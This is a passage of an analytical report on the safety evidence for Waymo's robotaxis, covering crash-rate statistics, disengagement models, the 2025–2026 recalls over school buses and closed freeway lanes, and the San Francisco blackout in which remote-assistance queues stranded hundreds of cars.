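The IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles or so, but this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. In the areas it studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, average human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

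The same human rate predicts about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo lists three crashes with serious injury or worse, so it has had at most three fatal ones, apart from any for which it could not obtain the police report. If it has had none, that would be strong evidence that its cars have fatal crashes less often than human drivers do, because drivers at the human rate would have none over that distance only about once in 400 times. Three would be weak evidence, because those drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Either count would be informative, and Waymo could reasonably publish it now.

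### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that λ stays the same for all n miles, but every software update could change it. Strictly speaking, miles driven on the old software are evidence about that software, so the count starts again after each update. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take well over a year, and the company would almost certainly change the software before then.

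Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so discarding all the earlier miles would go too far. Waymo pools data from its releases and notes that safety researchers commonly do this, even combining data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each. Waymo says it tests every new release separately before using it without a driver. Teoh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that studies of Waymo from 2017, 2024 and 2026 found similar reductions, of 64%, 55% and 68%.

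But pooling can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for 260 million miles, and an update then doubles the rate. After another 11 million miles, or less than three weeks at Waymo's pace, the pooled rate has risen only to 0.70. The recent miles alone would show about 15 injury crashes where the old rate predicted seven, which is enough to raise suspicion. Regulators would therefore learn more from injury crash rates broken down by month or release than from the lifetime rate, though most three-week periods would have no serious-injury crashes even if the rate of those crashes doubled.

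A new city raises similar doubts, because the streets, the weather and other people's driving all change. Waymo cites Atlanta as evidence that its safety record carries over. Over the first 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a statistically significant difference. It also reports no crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 1.2 expected for typical drivers over the same distance. The second result is weak evidence, because average human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes either. By June 2026, after 8.6 million miles, that chance was still about 15%.

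Waymo's record in other cities makes its clean record in Atlanta more believable. A car with 95% fewer serious crashes across all its cities is unlikely to be as dangerous as an average driver in one of them. But this argument is weaker the more the cities differ. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so the 271 million miles are almost no evidence of how safely its cars drive in it.

### Disengagements as recurrent events

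When a company has too few crashes to analyse, researchers often study disengagements, in which the test driver takes over from the software. A car can have many disengagements, so statisticians treat them as recurrent events, like the repeated breakdowns of a repairable machine.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled the reports that four companies filed in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They used a Poisson process whose rate can change over time. For car i on day t, the expected number of disengagements is

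λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × x_i(t),

where x_i(t) is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles. With λ₀ at 0.08, a car that drives 100 miles a day would have 0.008 disengagements a day, or one every 125 days. If λ₀ falls over time, the system is improving, at least by this measure.

| Company | Test cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Rate per thousand miles, start to end |
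|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 12,100 | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 8,300 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 4,400 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 1,700 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks because the starting rate is extremely uncertain. All of the company's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

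The researchers also tested whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others in the same fleet. They multiplied each car's disengagement rate by a random factor with an average of 1 and estimated how much that factor varied. The variation was close to zero for all four companies, as one would expect of cars that run the same software. Testing more cars therefore adds miles but not independent designs.

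The model describes the trend within one company fairly well, but it cannot rank the companies because the data do not record the speed or type of road. A company that tests on easy streets will have a lower count, whereas Cruise tested in San Francisco's city traffic and Zoox tested in its downtown. Waymo and Cruise had about the same rate by the end of 2019, but this does not show that they were equally safe.

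Company policy affects the number of reported disengagements just as much. Suppose that in a million miles a car gets into 10 dangerous situations and 90 that only look doubtful. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure will report 100 disengagements. If another company uses identical software but has its drivers wait for real danger, it will report 10 and appear ten times as reliable, although its testing is probably riskier for everyone else on the road.

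Researchers can adjust for differences that someone has recorded. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, give the usual form,

λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …),

where each z is a condition such as the type of road and each β measures its effect. If β for city streets were 1.1, for example, disengagements there would be three times as frequent. The California reports contain too little of this information, and they also leave out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as Lin and colleagues point out. The state has since changed its reporting rules, so older and newer figures are not directly comparable either.

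### Better on average, worse in one situation

A low crash rate can hide a dangerous habit, much as a good test score can hide errors on rare cases. In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles. Once every 20,000 miles, one of its cars reaches a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through against the lights. The cars get this wrong 20% of the time, compared with 1% for human drivers, and one mistake in 200 injures someone.

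| Over 100 million miles | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a police officer | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Mistakes at these junctions | 1,000 | 50 |
| Injury crashes at these junctions | 5 | 0.25 |
| Injury crashes everywhere else | 62 | 377 |
| All injury crashes | 67 | About 377 |

The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the same reduction that Waymo reports, but is twenty times as likely to make a mistake at these junctions. The five extra crashes would not stand out, because a total of 67 varies by about eight in either direction by chance. More miles would strengthen the evidence for the overall reduction without revealing the problem at the junctions.

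An investigator would find the problem quickly by counting mistakes instead of injuries, since the fleet makes about one mistake per 100,000 miles, which would be about 40 a week at Waymo's current mileage. But the investigator would have to know which situation to look for, and most of these mistakes would not appear in a crash report because nobody was hurt.

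## Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes, 2025–2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for situations its cars handled badly despite their low overall crash rate. The cars drove past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes (the subject of two recalls), failed to stop for flood water and moved off after a police officer had told them to wait. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and supply a remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can send them new software or limit where they drive, so it doesn't have to bring them to a workshop.

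### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The incident prompted an NHTSA investigation in October. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

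Atlanta's schools recorded six incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district documented 19, or about 1.5 a week as of 20 November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). In one Austin incident, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

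Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, these features sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

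The part of the software that decided whether the car should move was now receiving different predictions than before, although the streets of Austin had not changed. Distribution shift usually refers to a change in the environment, but changing one part of a system can also cause a covariate shift for the next part.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported no collisions.

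That explanation probably doesn't cover every incident. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, while the two districts had recorded 26 incidents by early December. Some incidents may not have led to citations, but others may have had causes that the fix did not address.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, 2025, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*). By 1 December, Austin had issued its 20th citation, for an incident that happened after the updates. By late January, the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation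 on 23 January.

The fix probably helped. Austin recorded four more incidents between 20 November and 23 January, a period with about six weeks of school. At the earlier rate, we would expect nine, and the chance of four or fewer would be about 5%.

Remote assistance staff may also have contributed to some incidents. NHTSA asked Waymo when its software or staff may let a car pass a stopped bus, and requested video of any remote assistance during the incidents. In its recall filing, Waymo attributed the problem only to the software and did not discuss the staff's role.

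In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The two districts had recorded only seven more incidents by late January, so either many more happened later or NHTSA is also counting incidents from other sources.

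The fix could have worked even if most incidents came after it, because the period after it is much longer. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 51 weeks afterwards. The weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. To tell whether the fix worked, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered stopped buses in each period.

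Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, usually with a camera on the bus, and acts on it. The first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one. Still, schools were in session for about 20 weeks between the start of April and early November. At Austin's winter rate, we would expect about 13 violations there alone in that time, so the absence of citations is good evidence of improvement if the district's enforcement stayed much the same and Waymo drove near the district's buses about as much. But the reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, roughly four months after the update that Peña had called better than human drivers.

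NHTSA is separately investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, which did not appear to involve a school bus. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to drive near schools at drop-off time, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

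### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo expanded its cars' operational design domain by offering freeway rides to some passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, told reporters that collisions would be more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity could differ from those on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

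Closed lanes were therefore a known hazard, but three rounds of incidents followed. The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn count comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on the car blog AutoSpies that summarised Waymo's later filing.

| 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures |
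| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall in June, began updating software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo cars were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents | California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November |

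Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo in May, told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and lights while police followed it. He said he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the cars, it cited two incidents in November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this manoeuvre, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead.

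The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents happened despite corrective action after the May incidents. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It was still working on the remedy when it filed the November recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

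The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes November's halt as Waymo's second freeway pause. Including the restrictions after the Phoenix events in April, the halt was at least the third time Waymo had limited its freeway driving in seven months.

The new incidents show that the June software did not solve the problem, though it may still have helped. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). If its cars drove more freeway miles after that, they also encountered more closures.

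### Floods and police officers

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. CBS News reports that cars still entered flooded streets, and that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May as a result. Waymo filed the recall before it had a final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) required it to amend the filing once it could describe one.

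The recall over police directing traffic did follow a collision. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' summary of the filing. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash and about two weeks before it filed the recall.

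### How many cars, and which causes Waymo disclosed

A recall covers every car running the affected software, so the number of vehicles recalled shows the size of the fleet, not how often the cars failed. The recalls also cover many of the same cars, so adding their totals would count those cars several times.

| Document | Vehicles | Software covered |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 (estimate) | Fifth generation |
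| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation |
| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway driving |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Fifth generation |
| Closed-lane and police recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth and sixth generations |

The two school-bus totals are harder to reconcile. Waymo's December 2025 filing gives 3,067 vehicles, but RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) says the company reported updating all 2,895 affected vehicles. Waymo may have corrected its count, or NHTSA may have excluded cars that had since left the fleet. The 172-car difference has no bearing on whether the fix worked.

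Waymo has disclosed far more about the cause of the school-bus defect than about the causes of the others, but it describes a change to the "method" of prediction without saying whether engineers retrained a model or changed something else. The defect came from the interaction between the predictions and the features for priority vehicles, so a learned model may not have been the only cause.

For the spring freeway events, Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These two faults need different repairs, and the filing does not give the number of cars affected by each. For the autumn events, Waymo referred publicly only to "unusual circumstances". In the flood filing, Waymo said that the car had detected the water, but it did not explain why the car had kept going.

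### What the cars had to understand

A car should usually get out of a bus's way, but when a school bus has its stop arm out, the car has to wait even if it seems to be blocking the bus. Driving software can recognise the bus correctly and still fail to wait.

In a construction zone, a car must follow cones and signs rather than its stored map, which may still show a closed lane as open. A gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, and the software can treat it as a safe way around a hazard in the open lane. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have added them to its maps beforehand. A traffic break starts without notice and moves along the road, so it can't be mapped in advance.

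An officer's signal still applies after a truck drives between the officer and the car, so the car's software has to store the instruction and determine when it has expired. Waymo's car may have lost an instruction much as Uber's software in Tempe lost its record of a pedestrian's past movements, though the published accounts do not establish how Waymo's software stored the signal.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that automated cars can identify everything on a road but often cannot "understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). His explanation fits the school-bus and flood cases well, because the cars detected the hazard and then chose the wrong action. It is a weaker fit for the freeway cases, where some cars may not have recognised the construction zone at all.

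### Why a fix can pass its tests and still fail

After an incident, developers can rebuild it in a simulator and change the software until the car behaves correctly. As with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, passing such a test is weak evidence about other situations. Even if they tried 20 new encounters chosen at random and the car passed them all, its true failure rate p could be as high as the solution to

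(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, or p ≈ 14%.

Waymo's school-bus failures were far less frequent than that. Peña said in January 2026 that the cars met thousands of school buses a week. If they met 5,000 a week and committed 2.5 violations, the rate was one violation in 2,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the new software would need about 6,000 encounters without a violation to show that it was better than the old.

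A fleet of 3,000 cars would meet that many buses in a little over a week, while 50 test cars with specialists at the wheel would need more than a year. So the first adequate test of such a fix takes place in normal service, around children. In Austin, it took about two weeks for a new citation to show that the November fix was incomplete.

Freeway closures are harder to test because many cars can fail at the same one. Seven cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area on one day, and a thousand cars passing the same set of cones correctly would be little evidence that they could handle a different layout. The earliest incidents in the November recall date from 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo resumed freeway driving. If layouts that the cars mishandled came up once every ten weeks on average, the fleet would have a one-in-four chance of going 14 weeks without encountering one, so three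 months without an incident could easily have looked like success.

Fixes also have side effects. The school-bus defect itself came from a change to the predictions. The June freeway software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. If the car slows too readily, it will brake for a few forgotten cones on the shoulder with fast traffic behind it. A car that waits too long near a school bus may block the bus from leaving.

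Developers need to repeat their other tests after every change, but small side effects can still go unnoticed and add up. Suppose a release affects 200 kinds of situation, and performance in each has an independent 1% chance of getting worse without anyone noticing. The chance of an unnoticed decline in at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

### What would show that a remedy works

For school buses, the most useful measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for each software version. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the data needed to calculate this: how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, the software version in each incident, and the results of Waymo's tests. Cameras on the buses could provide an independent count of violations over a full school term, including those that drew no citation.

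The same data would help test Peña's claim about human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives no rates for people or for Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would cover both on the same streets and at the same hours, because buses on busy roads have more cars around them.

Waymo could also compare cars with old and new software in the same city during the same weeks, which would remove the effect of school holidays. It could have done this briefly in November 2025, because the update took 12 days to reach all the cars. A longer comparison would have given better evidence, but it would have meant knowingly leaving a defect in cars that drive near children.

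On freeways, Waymo should count results by closure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 100 closures, it would need about 300 different closures without an entry. Engineers should not have used these closures to develop the fix, and the set should include unplanned closures and traffic breaks. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. If a specialist prevents an entry, Waymo should still count it as a failure. It should also report how often the cars braked for no good reason.

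Waymo's crash record cannot replace this evidence. The company's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and even if it included them, none of the closed-lane events would have counted as a crash.

### Lost service and permission to operate

Waymo lost little service to the school-bus recall. Austin's school district had asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, but Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The pause would have removed more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. Because Waymo kept driving during those hours, students bore the remaining risk while the company found out whether the fix worked.

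The freeway problems have been more expensive. The spring pause lasted 37 days. The November halt began with no end date and removed freeway trips from five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the biggest problem was access to airports, which he called "a huge fraction of the value" Waymo could gain. Where a street route exists, it takes longer. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 60 mph and 36 minutes at 20 mph, so a car could make about a third as many trips in the same time.

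In June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return to the freeway. In California, the DMV will now make that decision after reviewing evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The restriction is much narrower than Cruise's suspension in 2023, because Waymo can still carry passengers on California's city streets, including in Los Angeles, where it has more than 1,000 cars.

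## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: many cars failing at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions. Waymo's recalls had dealt with mistakes that a single car could make on its own, but this failure appeared only because hundreds of its cars faced the same problem at once.

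### From dark traffic lights to suspended service

Waymo at first would not disclose how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the main figures to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two per car. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

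The CPUC's definition covers only stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its count may include cars held up by ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders moved two cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), but city records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

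At two minutes each, the stops add up to 53 hours. The true total is higher, but when city supervisors asked in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to say, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The times below come from Waymo's filing, a city filing (SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit (2026) published.

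| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
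| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that the locations he listed are clear |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

### Delays to emergency crews and buses

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo blocked a bus or tram, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

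An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo. City staff phoned the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not record whether the delay harmed a patient. At 5:43, a dispatcher called about another Waymo that was completely blocking a street on the way to a fire, and was still on hold ten minutes later. The first fire crew had already arrived by then, but the car was delaying a second.

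Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That evening, the city also handled about 40% more 911 calls than usual, the large majority of them unrelated to driverless cars.

SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It says it often can't separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. The car near the substation was already in the way more than two and a half hours before Waymo noticed the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote assistance staff probably doesn't explain every blockage.

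Problems with Waymo's hotline had already appeared during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

### How the requests became a queue

The cars could cross most dark junctions. Waymo programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark lights, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved one.

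A car that was unsure whether to proceed asked remote assistance staff to confirm that it could, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. A single request delays the car by a few seconds, but on 20 December so many cars sent requests that the staff fell behind.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 200 arrive. The queue then grows by 120 a minute, and

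waiting time = requests in the queue / 80.

After 80 seconds, 160 requests are waiting and staff take two minutes to reach a new one, long enough to count as a stop under the CPUC's definition. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting and the wait for a new one is 15 minutes. If new requests then drop to 20 a minute, staff still need 20 minutes to clear the queue.

This delay may help explain why the city received the most reports after Waymo had suspended service. The cars also still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking place.

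The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car does not reach another junction and so sends no new requests. Suppose 800 cars each send a request after every four minutes of driving. At first, they send 200 a minute. As more cars wait, fewer are driving, and the queue levels off at 480 cars. The 320 still driving then send 80 requests a minute, which equals the rate at which requests are answered, and each waiting car waits six minutes for an answer.

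| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | Only those staff are helping | Under a minute |
| 400 | 100 | 80 | 1 minute |
| 800 | 200 | 480 | 6 minutes |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,280 | 16 minutes |

Below about 320 cars there is almost no queue, so the procedure would have looked safe in any power cut that affected fewer cars. But doubling the number of cars from 400 to 800 makes the wait six times as long. A company could therefore exceed this limit by adding cars, without changing its software.

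The power cut was a common-cause failure, but the cars also shared a small group of staff, so each car's request made the others wait longer. Cars can fail together in this way even when they are far apart and have no contact.

### What part mobile networks played

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A poor connection could have delayed a car's request or the reply. But in its filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention mobile networks.

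The evidence mostly supports Waymo's explanation. A car with no connection could not have received an answer, but nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on. Dispatchers who phoned the company got through and then waited on hold, which suggests that Waymo was short of hotline staff too. This doesn't rule out network congestion in individual cases, since a slow connection and a slow answer have the same effect on the car. Telling them apart would require Waymo to publish when each request left the car, when it reached the staff and when the answer got back to the car.

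In a longer power cut, mobile base stations could run out of backup power while the traffic lights were still dark. Cars would then be unable to request help, however many staff were on duty. When the connection returned, their requests could arrive in a burst, like those from phones reconnecting after a network outage.

### Why testing one car at a time misses this

A test might send one car to a dark traffic light, where it asks for confirmation, gets an answer within seconds from a free member of staff, and crosses safely. Repeating the test 10,000 times would give 10,000 passes, because the car never shares the staff with other cars. A closed-loop simulation with one Waymo and immediate answers has the same gap.

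Stanford CIS pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff may have to free particular cars first. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while another Waymo is still blocking it.

A fleet-level test would load the whole operation at once. Developers could simulate hundreds of cars and send their requests to real staff, with no more people on duty than on an ordinary Saturday. The test should include:

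- a blackout that spreads until staff can't keep up, so that the company learns its limit
- traffic jams that leave the cars few places to pull over
- weak mobile connections, and depots without power
- calls from emergency dispatchers during the busiest minutes
- a suspension of service, timed until the last car has left the road

The longest waits matter more than the average, because one car blocking an ambulance can do more harm than a hundred stopped on quiet streets. The company would also need to repeat the test as its fleet grows, because in the example above, passing with 200 cars would be no evidence that it would pass with 800.

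Such a test would also help set a rule for what a car does when nobody answers. The car could wait, as Waymo's cars did, pull over before the junction, or cross without an answer. Crossing keeps traffic moving but could cause a crash if the car has misread the situation.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to require exercises of this kind, both tabletop and on the road. A tabletop exercise is cheap and can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't measure how long 800 cars would wait.

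### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross intersections with fewer requests. On 20 December, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began, so an earlier alert could help a lot. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told supervisors that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added.

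Cutting the number of requests is probably the most useful of these changes, but in the example with 800 cars, it would take a cut of more than 60% to remove the queue. Halving the requests would shorten the wait from six minutes to two, while doubling the staff would shorten it to one. With fewer requests, though, staff have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Waymo has not published how often staff told a car to wait, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the confirmations added.

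Philip Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote assistance in a disaster. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the agency's current rulemaking.

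San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet, and to give cities data on where cars stop and for how long. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on emergency plans. The proceeding is still open.

California's DMV went further when it updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. CDLLife reports that the DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet. The emergency provisions took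 effect on 1 July.

A state law from 2024 already required the 30-second rule, so it was not a response to the blackout. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still take 40 minutes to move a car. The two-minute deadline addresses that delay directly, but a car in gridlock may have no room to move.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck at once in San Francisco again, this time without a power cut. They were caught in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. The cars lacked charge and road space rather than answers about traffic lights, so Waymo's blackout update could not have prevented this.

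Waymo paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on November 23, 2026, because of approaching storms, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Its cars had caused traffic jams during flooding the week before. Pausing early keeps the cars out of the way and reduces the load on remote assistance staff, but it only works for events that can be forecast, which excludes earthquakes and the substation fire.

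## Forecasting at a US mobile operator: accuracy lost as the network changes

Mobile operators forecast demand months ahead because new capacity takes time to plan and install. Unlike a robotaxi entering a closed lane, a forecasting model that loses accuracy gives no visible sign of failure. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at three universities and Verizon, was an early large measurement of this decline. The researchers found that models lost accuracy as the network and its customers changed, and that regular retraining did not always restore it.

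### Four years of records from one city

The researchers had daily records from January 2018 to March 2022 for base stations in and around a large US city. The data covered 412 stations throughout, and up to 898 as the network grew. Each record held 224 key performance indicators (KPIs), and the models had to forecast six of them 180 days ahead, the minimum time an operator needs to add capacity:

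- the volume of data downloaded and the peak number of active users
- download speed and successful radio connections
- the rate of dropped calls and the share of time lost to gaps in voice calls

The team tried four families of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and bagging averages many separate trees. A nearest-neighbour model relies on the most similar past cases, and an LSTM is a neural network for sequences. To compare indicators with different units, the researchers divided the typical error by the indicator's range:

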